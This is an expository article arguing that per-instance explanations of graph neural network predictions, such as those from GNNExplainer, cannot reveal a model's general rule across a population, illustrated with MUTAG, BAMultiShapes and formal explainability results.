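# Why Explaining a Graph Neural Network One Prediction at a Time Does Not Show How It Behaves Across a Population

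## Graph neural networks and how a single prediction is explained

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. Molecules have this form, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so do social networks, citation records and power grids. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) reports that GNNs have become the standard choice for such data. Models with the same basic design forecast global weather and predict whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth.

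A trained GNN outputs a prediction but no reason for it. The best-known method for explaining these predictions is *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which takes one prediction and identifies the part of the input graph that mattered most to it. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) argued in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* that explanations of this kind give no general picture of the model, take too much computation on very large data sets, and support trust less well than broader explanations.

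### Molecules as graphs

Both groups tested their methods on MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules in which each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. Each node also has a list of numbers, called node features, which in MUTAG record the atom's chemical element. *MAGE* (2024) reports an average of 30.32 atoms and 30.77 bonds per molecule. A connected graph without rings has one fewer edge than nodes, so these averages correspond to roughly one and a half rings per molecule.

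Each molecule is labeled mutagenic or non-mutagenic for its effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Such labels come from the Ames test, which measures whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. *Computers and drug discovery* (Kazius, 2008) defines a mutagen as a compound with at least one positive Ames result and a nonmutagen as one whose results are all negative.

A toxicophore is a chemical substructure related to a toxic effect. *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* recounts that Kazius and co-workers derived 29 toxicophores for mutagenicity from 4,337 structures. Work on explaining GNNs has concentrated on two groups, the nitro group (NO2, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) and the amino group (NH2), which are known to be mutagenic when attached to carbon rings. Graph researchers use the broader term motif for any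 small recurring pattern of connected nodes, such as a ring or a nitro group.

Two data sets are called MUTAG. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) lists one with 188 graphs, all nitro compounds from a 1991 study by Debnath and colleagues. The other has 4,337 graphs, comes from 2005 work by Kazius and colleagues, and is also called Mutagenicity. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use the name MUTAG for the larger set, though Ying and colleagues cite the 1991 study as its source.

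### Message passing

A GNN works by neighbourhood aggregation, which most papers call message passing. Every node starts with its features as its vector. The network then runs through several layers, and in each layer every node combines its own vector with information from its neighbours. Ying and colleagues divide the work of layer $l$ into three computations:

1. Message. For each pair of linked nodes $i$ and $j$, the network computes $m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij})$. The inputs are the two nodes' vectors from the previous layer and the type of link between them, for example a single or a double bond.
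2. Aggregate. For each node $i$, the network merges the messages from all its neighbours into one vector, $M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l}\})$, for instance by adding or averaging them.
3. Update. The network computes the node's new vector from the merged message and the old vector, $h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$.

Different choices of the three functions give different architectures. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common type, the graph convolutional network, in which the message is the neighbour's vector and the aggregate is a mean. All GNNs in this family share two properties. The aggregate does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and the network applies the same trained weights at every node, so one model can process a molecule of ten atoms or of a hundred. Bahi traces both the strengths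 and the typical failures of GNNs to these two properties.

In a nitro group, information from the two oxygens and the neighboring carbon reaches the nitrogen atom's vector after one layer. After two layers, information from the oxygens also reaches the carbon's vector, although no bond joins them to it. After $L$ layers, each atom's vector reflects everything up to $L$ bonds away. Luo and colleagues used a three-layer network in their experiments, so each atom's final vector reflects its surroundings up to three bonds away. Ying and colleagues call the nodes and edges within this reach the node's computation graph. Nothing outside the computation graph can have influenced the node's final vector, so an explanation of the node's prediction only has to consider what is inside it.

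In node classification, the network turns each node's final vector into probabilities for that node's possible classes. Ying and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical social network in which a GNN uses information about the people around a person to predict which sport that person will take up. In graph classification, the network first pools the final vectors of all the nodes into a single vector, then uses it to compute class probabilities for the whole graph. Predicting mutagenicity is graph classification because the label applies to the whole molecule rather than to individual atoms.

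An instance is whatever receives a prediction, such as a node in node classification or a whole graph in graph classification. The population is all the instances the model is applied to, or a stated class of them. For a mutagenicity model, the population might be the 4,337 molecules in MUTAG, all the compounds in a company's library, or only the compounds the model classifies as mutagenic.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining a model

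Suppose a trained GNN gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. That number does not show which atoms or bonds produced it. Reading the weights does not help much either, because the layers have repeatedly mixed each atom's vector with those of its neighbours. Scoring each edge separately and adding up the scores is also unreliable. Ying and colleagues point out that an edge sometimes matters only when another path in the graph closes a ring with it, and adding up their individual effects then misses their joint effect.

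One response is to build the explanation into the model. What Kakkad and colleagues call self-interpretable networks contain one module that selects a subgraph and another that predicts from that subgraph alone, and the two train together. They note that these networks are easier to interpret but often less accurate. Post hoc methods instead start from a trained model, keep its weights fixed, and examine how its output depends on its input. These methods work on existing models, though Kakkad and colleagues warn that they may pick out features with only a spurious connection to the task. GNNExplainer and the method that Luo and colleagues proposed in its place are both post hoc.

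A post hoc explanation describes the model and only indirectly the chemistry. The graph classifiers that Ying and colleagues trained were at least 85% accurate, so up to 15% of their predictions were wrong. An accurate explanation of a wrong prediction identifies what caused the error, which is one of the method's main uses in debugging.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction on one instance. A global explanation concerns the model's treatment of a whole class or population. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a review of work on brain connectivity in dementia, puts the difference in terms of inputs and outputs. A local explainer computes

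$$E_i = \mathrm{local}(G_i, f, \hat{y}_i),$$

where $E_i$ is the explanation, $G_i$ one patient's graph with its node features, $f$ the trained model and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's output for that patient. A global explainer computes

$$E = \mathrm{global}(\mathcal{D}, f),$$

with the entire data set $\mathcal{D}$ in place of the single graph. The index $i$ has gone from the result, because there is now one explanation and not one per patient.

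Many papers call local explanations instance-level and global explanations model-level. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), an instance-level explanation is typically a map of importance over the nodes, edges or features of one input. A model-level explanation is typically a summary of what the model has learned over the data set, often given as a graph with the pattern typical of a class. It is debatable whether the two kinds compete. *GRAFT* (2026), which introduces a global method, holds that local explainers answer a different question and do not compete with it.

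### How GNNExplainer works

GNNExplainer produces local explanations. Given a trained GNN and one of its predictions, it returns an explanation subgraph, which is the part of the input graph it marks as important, and a small set of node features. It tries to find a small part of the graph that would lead the model to make much the same prediction if it were the only input.

Ying and colleagues express this as a problem of maximising mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be the model's predicted class and $G_S$ a candidate subgraph. Leaving the node features aside, the objective is

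$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

$H$ stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all the classes are equally likely. The term $H(Y)$ depends only on the trained model, whose weights are fixed, and so it stays the same whichever subgraph one tries. Maximising the difference therefore comes down to minimising the other term, the conditional entropy

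$$H(Y \mid G = G_S) = -\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid G_S}\left[\log P_\Phi(Y \mid G = G_S)\right],$$

in which $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the GNN assigns when it receives only $G_S$. The best subgraph is the one that leaves the model least uncertain. The name "mutual information" is a little loose for this quantity. Mutual information proper averages over the possible values of both variables and cannot be negative, whereas the difference above is for one fixed subgraph and falls below zero if the model is less certain about the subgraph than about the whole graph.

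Low uncertainty alone is not quite what a user wants. Take two classes and a subgraph on which the model's probability for "mutagenic" drops to 0.05. The entropy there is 0.199 (using natural logarithms), lower than the 0.325 of the original prediction at 0.90, because the model is now very sure of the opposite answer. For the question "why does the trained model predict this class?" Ying and colleagues accordingly replace the entropy with a cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

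$$\text{loss} = -\log P_\Phi(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = G_S).$$

On the misleading subgraph this loss is 3.00, against 0.105 for the whole graph, and the search steers away from it.

Finding the best subgraph by trying them all would require a separate run of the GNN for each one. Each edge is either included or left out, so a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subgraphs. A molecule with 31 bonds, about the MUTAG average, has more than two billion. Limiting the search to subgraphs of exactly ten bonds still leaves about 44 million. The computation graph of a node in a social network can have far more edges than a molecule has bonds.

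GNNExplainer avoids the search by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 instead of deciding whether to keep or remove it. The full set of weights is called the edge mask. The method stores an unrestricted number for each edge in a matrix $M$ and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the adjacency matrix $A_c$, which records which nodes are linked, and runs the GNN on the weighted graph $A_c \odot \sigma(M)$. Each weight scales the messages sent along its edge, so a weight of 0.9 leaves them almost intact and a weight of 0.1 nearly removes them. The node features stay in place, so an atom whose bonds all have weights near zero still enters the pooled vector, but it exchanges almost nothing with its neighbours.

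Each weight in the mask can be read as the probability that its edge appears in a randomly drawn subgraph, independently of the other edges. Strictly, one would then average the loss over many such subgraphs, but GNNExplainer instead runs the network once on the averaged graph. This shortcut is mathematically justified only if the loss is a convex function of the graph, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks it is not. They rely on their experimental finding that the procedure often finds good explanations despite this.

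Because the weights in $M$ are continuous, the loss has a slope, so the method can use gradient descent, the technique that also trains neural networks. At each step it computes how the loss would change if each entry of $M$ went up slightly, then moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The GNN's own weights do not change. Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 steps, or epochs, for each explanation.

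The whole graph usually reproduces the prediction very well, so minimising the loss alone does little to remove anything from it. The method therefore adds penalties. A size penalty, weighted at 0.005 in the published experiments, grows with the sum of the mask, which favours keeping only the edges that lower the loss. An entropy penalty on the individual entries pushes them towards 0 or 1. The same optimisation also learns a second mask, over the node features, to pick out the features that matter.

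The last step turns the weights back into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues find the highest threshold that still leaves an explanation of a chosen minimum size, and delete every edge with a lower weight. In graph classification, they then keep the largest connected piece. The user chooses the minimum size based on what they already know about the data. For the synthetic data, it was the size of the known right answer, and for MUTAG it was ten, or about a third of an average molecule.

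To check that GNNExplainer finds the right edges, Ying and colleagues built graphs in which they knew what determined the labels. One consists of a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node, house-shaped motifs attached. A node's class depends on whether it lies at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or in none. Once a GNN has learned these classes, a good explanation for a node in a house should consist of that house's edges. Across four such data sets, GNNExplainer identified the planted edges 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives, which used gradients or attention weights. For MUTAG, they instead showed a picture of an example explanation, a subgraph containing a carbon ring together with NH2 and NO2 groups.

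### A worked example

A chain of two carbons with a nitro group at the end, hydrogens left out, forms a graph small enough to follow by hand. Its four edges are a carbon–carbon bond, a carbon–nitrogen bond and two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Suppose a trained GNN gives this graph a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic (the probabilities here are invented). With only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds kept, the probability is 0.88, and with only one of them kept, it is 0.30. The table gives the loss for each case, first alone and then with a size penalty at two strengths.

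| Bonds kept | Probability of "mutagenic" | Loss | Loss plus 0.005 per bond | Loss plus 0.02 per bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.88 | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.30 | 1.204 | 1.209 | 1.224 |

Dropping the two carbon bonds raises the loss by only 0.022. Dropping one of the remaining bonds raises it by a further 1.076, nearly fifty times as much. Without a penalty, the whole graph has the lowest loss of the three. With a penalty of 0.02 per bond, the pair of nitrogen–oxygen bonds has the lowest loss, and the switch happens at about 0.011 per bond. At 0.005, the strength Ying and colleagues used, the penalised loss would still be lowest for all four bonds, so the reduction to two would have to come from the size the user sets at the thresholding step.

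GNNExplainer uses gradient descent instead of comparing the rows of such a table. It gives every bond a starting weight and adjusts all four weights at once. Under the stronger penalty, the weights might end near 0.95 and 0.93 for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and near 0.10 for the other two, so any threshold between these groups selects the nitrogen–oxygen bonds. The explanation is then that, for this molecule and this trained model, those two bonds together are enough to keep the prediction at "mutagenic" with almost its original probability, but one of them alone is not.

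GNNExplainer has to optimise a new mask for each molecule. A mask has one entry for each edge of one particular graph, so it cannot be reused for a molecule with different atoms and bonds, and GNNExplainer saves nothing else from the optimisation. Explaining the predictions for all of MUTAG therefore means optimising 4,337 separate masks, and each new molecule needs another. Ying and colleagues proposed a way to align several finished explanations to form a prototype for a class, but each of those explanations still comes from its own optimisation.

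### The argument against explaining one instance at a time

The objection to explaining one prediction at a time is older than GNNExplainer. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018) raised it about machine-learning models in general in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*. They wrote that the interpretation methods of the time worked on one data sample each, which is of little use to someone who wants "the general picture of the model". For them, that picture consists of the most important rules a model has learned, meaning those that affect a substantial portion of the data. Their simplest example is linear regression, where a coefficient is the amount the output changes when one input variable goes up by one unit, and it is the same for every sample.

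Yang and colleagues also gave practical reasons. Developers train and test modern models on millions of samples, and no researcher can review an interpretation of each. Some decisions also concern a whole population. For example, someone using a model to inform a change in economic policy would find one estimate of the overall effect more useful than thousands of local explanations. They also argued that if the general rules inside a model make sense to people, people have more reason to trust that it will work well in the real world. They proposed condensing many local explanations into a single decision tree.

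In the same year, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018) reached a similar position in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, from work on image recognition. They objected that explanations of individual decisions do not apply to future cases, so a developer who has seen why a network classified one image as it did still cannot predict where it will go wrong next. They considered explaining a few representative predictions, but rejected this because such a selection cannot describe the full mapping from inputs to outputs that the model has learned.

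Luo and colleagues brought the argument to graphs. In their introduction they cite Guo and colleagues for the view that interpreting each instance independently does not provide a global understanding of a model, and they apply it to GNNExplainer by name, describing its explanations as "painstakingly customized" for single instances. The fullest statement comes in section 4.3 of the paper. It opens with a concession, that GNNExplainer's explanations preserve local fidelity, meaning that they agree with the model's behaviour on the instance in question. Three premises follow within a few lines:

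- Explanations of single instances do not help anyone to understand the general picture of the model across a population.
- People now apply GNNs to graph data with millions of instances, and on data sets of that size the cost of producing local explanations one by one can be prohibitive.
- Explanations with a global view of the model, on the other hand, secure users' trust.

Luo and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues for the premise about the general picture, and reuse their phrase. They cite a 2018 paper on GNNs in web-scale recommender systems, which suggest items to users, for the millions of instances. For trust, they cite the 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that introduced LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. They word the trust premise as "ascertain users' trust", and only the "on the other hand" before it marks the comparison with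 local explanations.

Yang and colleagues were concerned with the time it takes a person to read the explanations. In Luo and colleagues' paper, the concern shifts to the computation needed to produce them, because GNNExplainer "has to be retrained for every single explanation". They add that an explainer able to handle new instances without retraining would be more efficient on large data sets. Their method, PGExplainer, is a network that trains once on many instances and then explains others.

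Researchers still argue that explanations of single predictions may not generalize. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) describes trying to interpret NuGraph2, a GNN from neutrino physics, with GNNExplainer. The method helped find the causes of particular misclassifications, but the physicists had to search for informative examples themselves, with no guarantee that what they inferred from one graph would hold for the problem as a whole. They turned to studying how the network separates general concepts.

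## Why explanations of single graphs leave the model's general rule open

Explanations of single predictions do not give a general picture of a model, partly for a logical reason. An explanation of one prediction can be entirely correct and still fit several rules that give different answers on other graphs.

### Four claims about a motif

Suppose a local explanation marks the nitro group in a molecule that a GNN classifies as mutagenic. A reader could take this to support any of the four claims in the table, where $f$ is the model, $G$ a graph, $M$ the motif and $c$ the class.

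| Claim | Meaning for the nitro group | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | It mattered to this prediction on this molecule | Concerns $f$ on one $G$ and its parts |
| Sufficiency | The model classifies every molecule that has one as mutagenic | $M \subseteq G \Rightarrow f(G)=c$, for all $G$ in the population |
| Necessity | Every molecule that the model classifies as mutagenic has one | $f(G)=c \Rightarrow M \subseteq G$, for all $G$ in the population |
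| Discrimination | It is more common among molecules classified as mutagenic than among the rest | $\Pr(M \subseteq G \mid f(G)=c) > \Pr(M \subseteq G \mid f(G) \neq c)$ |

Only importance concerns a single molecule. A motif can be sufficient, necessary, or both, and one that is both separates the classes perfectly.

Researchers also use "sufficient" and "necessary" for a single graph, which causes some confusion. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, call a subgraph sufficient if the GNN makes the same prediction from it alone, and necessary if the prediction changes without it. Both tests use only one input graph. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a comparison of GNN explainers, reports sufficiency as the share of graphs whose explanation subgraph yields the original prediction. This share is computed over a whole data set, but each explanation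 is tested only on its own graph. An explainer could score 100% with a different subgraph for each of a thousand graphs, even if none of those subgraphs would produce the same class when added to another graph.

### One explanation that fits three rules

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, built BAMultiShapes, a data set of 1,000 graphs in which the right rule involves a combination of motifs. Each graph starts as a Barabási–Albert graph, a random network grown by linking new nodes preferentially to nodes that already have many links. They then left it unchanged or attached one or more of three motifs at random positions: a house, a grid, and a wheel (a ring of nodes joined to a central hub). A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three motifs, and to class 0 otherwise.

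If a trained model puts a graph with a house and a grid in class 1, and a local explainer marks exactly those two motifs, the model could be following the correct rule, "exactly two motifs". It could just as well be following "at least two motifs" or "a house with a grid". The table gives the class under each rule for all eight motif combinations, along with the training accuracy of Azzolin and colleagues' GNN.

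| Motifs in the graph | House with grid | At least two | Exactly two (correct) | Accuracy of the trained GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| House | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Grid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| House, grid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| House, wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| Grid, wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| House, grid, wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The three rules give the same prediction for this graph, so the explanation fits all of them. The model's prediction for a graph with a house and a wheel would rule out either "house with grid" or the other two rules. Its prediction for a graph with all three motifs would separate "exactly two" from the rest, and it takes both graphs to tell the three rules apart.

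A good local explanation carries more information than one row of the table. If the house and the grid together are the smallest subgraph that the model still puts in class 1, then it must put the house alone, the grid alone and the plain network in class 0. That settles four of the eight rows. The other four contain a wheel, and the explained graph has no wheel, so explaining it leaves those rows open. Assuming that the model responds only to which motifs are present, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, and this explanation narrows them to 16.

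The GNN that Azzolin and colleagues trained learned a rule close to "at least two motifs". It misclassified every graph with all three. Such graphs are rare in BAMultiShapes and absent from its test set, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. A local explanation of a misclassified graph could also look normal, because a house and a grid correctly indicate class 1 in other graphs. The formula from GLGExplainer, Azzolin and colleagues' method for combining local explanations, did reproduce the error.

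The motif itself can also be ambiguous. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports a model that appeared to use only partly correct features of the class it was meant to recognise. To check, the researchers built graphs outside the class that contained misleading patterns, and the GNN assigned a large portion of them to the class. On an ordinary graph from the class, an explanation that marks the complete motif would look right, but it would not show that the model also accepts patterns that only partly match the motif.

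### Carbon rings in MUTAG

The same problem occurs with real molecules. Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, so the rings do not distinguish the classes. In the MUTAG example they show, PGExplainer marked both nitro groups in full, while GNNExplainer marked the carbon rings and only part of a nitro group, which they count against it.

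Whether it was a mistake depends on which of the four claims the explanation is meant to support. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic exactly when it has a nitro group attached to a carbon ring. The ring is necessary for that prediction, so removing it changes the result. But the presence of a ring may still discriminate poorly between mutagenic molecules and others. If all 500 mutagenic molecules in a set of 1,000 have rings and so do 450 of the others, finding a ring raises the probability that a molecule is mutagenic only from 50% to about 53%. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude that rings make molecules mutagenic, even if an explainer correctly marked the ring as important.

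Researchers disagree about the correct explanation here. Luo and colleagues treat the nitro and amino groups as the right answer and the rings as background. For their example molecule, Tan and colleagues instead use nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group. A search for a sufficient subgraph returns the nitrobenzene together with extra edges from other carbon rings, because the prediction stays the same with those edges included. A search for a necessary subgraph returns only three edges, which are enough to break up the nitrobenzene but not to show what it is. Their method optimises for both sufficiency and necessity and recovers the nitrobenzene. This explains the one molecule better, but it does not establish how the model treats nitrobenzene in others.

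### Absent motifs and counts

Some rules depend on what a graph lacks. Under "exactly two motifs", a graph with a house and a grid is in class 1 partly because it has no wheel, but a subgraph of the input cannot show that a wheel is missing. Class 0 predictions are even harder to explain this way, since a plain network has none of the three motifs but a method that returns a subgraph must still mark something. MUTAG has a similar gap. Luo and colleagues found no explicit motifs for non-mutagenic molecules and measured the accuracy of explanations only on mutagenic ones.

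Subgraph explanations also have difficulty with rules about counts. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) introduces RedBlueNodes, a data set in which every node is red or blue and the task is to predict which colour is more common. A subgraph can show some red nodes, but not that they outnumber the blue ones. The researchers paired a GNN that selects subgraphs with a linear model that adds up the node features. The linear model recovered the correct rule, an inequality between the two totals, and switching it off cut accuracy from 100% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. On AIDS, a widely used set of molecules, a rule about the number of nodes was enough for a perfect score.

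Explanations of images can have the same limitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". An explanation made of image patches cannot express this rule, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Why local fidelity does not imply global fidelity

Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it matches how the model behaves near the instance being explained. They state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because features that matter across the whole population may not matter near a particular instance, and vice versa.

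Their method, LIME, shows why. It generates altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $x$ is the instance, $z$ an altered version, $z'$ a simplified description of $z$, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ a width that the user chooses. With $\sigma = 1$, LIME weights an error at distance 3 by $e^{-9}$, about one eight-thousandth of the weight it gives the same error at $x$. LIME can therefore fit a straight line closely to one stretch of a curved boundary, with no guarantee that the line fits the rest.

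GNNExplainer never adds edges, so its vicinity contains only reduced versions of the graph being explained. In the BAMultiShapes example, that vicinity includes no graph with a wheel.

Ribeiro and colleagues add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if global fidelity means agreement on every instance, but researchers usually measure it as an average, in which case it fails. For example, the rule "exactly two" describes the trained GNN very well on a population with no three-motif graphs, but it is wrong about every three-motif graph the model might later receive.

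### Measuring how far a local explanation holds

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures of how well a local explanation carries over to other instances. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation that a method gives for instance $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of instances in the population. Consistency is the probability that another instance with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

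$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x' \in_\mu C}\big(f(x')=f(x)\big), \qquad C=\{x' : e(x')=e(x)\}.$$

Sufficiency is defined the same way, except that $C$ is the set of all instances to which the explanation applies, whether or not the method produced that explanation for them. The global versions are averages over the population. These definitions work for any model and any type of input. They cover GNNs if an explanation subgraph "applies" to every graph that contains it. The paper's experiments, however, used text and tables.

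Suppose the eight motif combinations in BAMultiShapes are equally common, the model assigns class 1 to graphs with exactly two motifs, and the explainer marks the two motifs in each of those graphs. The explanation "house and grid" then has a consistency of 1, because only graphs with exactly those two motifs receive it. Its sufficiency is 0.5, because half of the graphs containing a house and a grid also contain the third motif, and the model puts those in class 0. If the model instead assigns class 1 to graphs with at least two motifs, the sufficiency is 1.

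The result depends on the population. If only one in a hundred graphs with a house and a grid also has a wheel, the sufficiency under "exactly two" rises to 0.99. Dasgupta and colleagues show this dependence by splitting a data set of census records into two populations with different mixes of classes. Of the four explanation methods they compared, Anchors had the highest consistency in one population and SHAP in the other. They advise checking an explainer on the population where people will use it before deploying it.

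Such checks require explanations that recur. If a method can give $N$ different explanations, a sample of

$$n \geq N \cdot \frac{12}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

instances is enough to estimate either global measure with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. For ten explanations and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 68,000 instances. It is a guarantee for the worst case, and fewer may do in practice. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations needed about 4,300 records before the estimate reached 0.9, when the true value was 1.

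If every explanation is different, no finite sample is large enough to estimate an explainer's consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers for the same model and population can give identical explanations on any finite sample, even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. GNNExplainer will seldom give two molecules exactly the same mask, so an evaluator would first have to group similar explanation subgraphs. Grouping can make the estimate much more accurate. On the census data, using coarser explanations for SHAP raised its estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95, close to the true value of 1.

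### Formal results for graph classifiers

Azzolin and colleagues proved the formal result closest to Luo and colleagues' premise in the 2025 paper that introduced RedBlueNodes. They define a trivial explanation as a smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the whole graph, and prove that, under idealised conditions, several popular self-explainable GNNs are trained to produce such explanations. They expect, but do not prove, that the findings extend to many post hoc methods, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which also look for a minimal subgraph.

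The main example uses two classifiers that a GNN can express. One classifies a graph as positive if it has at least one edge, and the other does so if every node has at least one edge. The trivial explanations are the graph's single edges when both classify it as positive, and its single nodes when both classify it as negative. The two classifiers therefore have identical explanations on every graph where they agree, even though they follow different rules.

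Collecting more explanations does not help in this case, because the pooled explanations from all the graphs on which the classifiers agree are also identical. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a global explanation built from them may be uninformative as well. The classifiers can be told apart by a graph on which their predictions differ, such as one edge plus an isolated node.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that a stricter kind of explanation, the prime implicant explanation, can differ between classifiers whose trivial explanations are the same. A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph $R$ of $G$ such that the prediction stays the same on $R$ and on every larger subgraph of $G$ that contains it. Nothing can be removed from $R$ without losing this property. In a triangle, a single edge is a prime implicant explanation for "at least one edge". It is not one for "every node has an edge",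 because adding the third node without its edges changes the prediction, so the explanation needs two edges. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that trivial and prime implicant explanations coincide for positive predictions when the rule only requires certain things to exist in the graph, as "house with grid" and "at least two motifs" do.

Even a prime implicant explanation of a single graph does not settle which of the three rules the model follows in the BAMultiShapes example. For the graph with a house and a grid, the explanation is the same under all three rules, since the definition considers only subgraphs of that graph. The graph with all three motifs is more informative. Under "exactly two" its class is 0, and the prime implicant explanation consists of all three motifs together, because removing any one of them would change the class to 1. A trivial explanation of the same prediction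 could be a single node. However, finding and checking prime implicant explanations involves running the model on all possible subgraphs, and the explanations can grow with the size of the graph.

### Formal results for models with fixed features

Other researchers have proved theorems comparing local and global explanations for models that take a fixed list of features, such as the columns of a table. These theorems do not apply directly to GNNs, whose inputs vary in size. They become relevant if every graph can be described by the same features, such as whether it contains a house, grid or wheel motif, and the model's output depends only on those features.

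Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define a local sufficient reason for an input $x$ as a set of features $S$ that fixes the prediction, whatever values the remaining features $\bar{S}$ take:

$$\forall z:\; f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})=f(x).$$

A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a local sufficient reason at every input $x$. The researchers prove that the number of minimal local sufficient reasons for a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features. A model whose output is not constant has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason.

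They also prove that local explanations can determine this global one. A local contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction for some input. The smallest set that shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason, across all inputs, is the smallest global sufficient reason. For example, if the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, one such set is {2, 4}. But the theorem requires the contrastive reasons for every possible input, and with $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ inputs.

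Whether local or global explanations are easier to compute depends on the model. For decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for global explanations but is NP-complete for local ones, so no efficient method is known for the local task. For neural networks with hidden layers, both tasks are hard and the local one is harder. For linear classifiers, an efficient method is known for the local task but not for the global one. These results concern exact explanations in the worst case, whereas GNNExplainer computes only approximate ones.

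A global sufficient reason also leaves part of the rule open. In BAMultiShapes it would be {house, grid} for "house with grid", but {house, grid, wheel} for both "at least two" and "exactly two". It identifies the features that matter and not how they combine. In larger models it often includes nearly every feature, as Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They study a more flexible version, in which fixing the features in $S$ has to preserve the prediction only with an average probability of at least $\delta$:

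$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\Pr_{z}\big(f(z)=f(x) \mid z_S=x_S\big)\big] \geq \delta.$$

When the eight combinations are equally common and $S$ = {house, grid}, this average is 1 for "house with grid", 0.75 for "at least two" and 0.625 for "exactly two". The graded measure thus distinguishes three rules that the explanation of one graph could not. The researchers prove that when the distribution comes from a finite data set, a global explanation from which no feature can be dropped can be found in polynomial time for any model. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks.

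*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) defines a global necessary reason for a class as a condition that every instance in the class meets, written as a list of equalities and inequalities joined by "and". For "house with grid", the most informative such condition is that the graph has both motifs. For "at least two" and "exactly two", no condition of this form is informative, because no single motif is present in every class 1 graph and no two motifs always occur together or always apart. A global explanation can therefore be correct but uninformative if its language does not suit the rule.

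### Whether enough local explanations would settle the rule

For BAMultiShapes, a careful person could work out the model's rule from enough local explanations, read alongside its predictions. The explanations would show that houses, grids and wheels are the motifs to look at. If the model responds to nothing else, one prediction for each of the eight combinations of present and absent motifs would then determine the rule.

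If we already know that a model only checks whether a graph contains one particular motif, one exact explanation is enough to identify the rule, because the smallest subgraph that gets a positive prediction is that motif. Many of the data sets used to test GNN explainers have labels based on motifs, so local explanations may look more informative on them than they would elsewhere. In propositional logic, the full set of prime implicants is always enough to reconstruct a formula, as Azzolin and colleagues point out, though there can be exponentially many of them.

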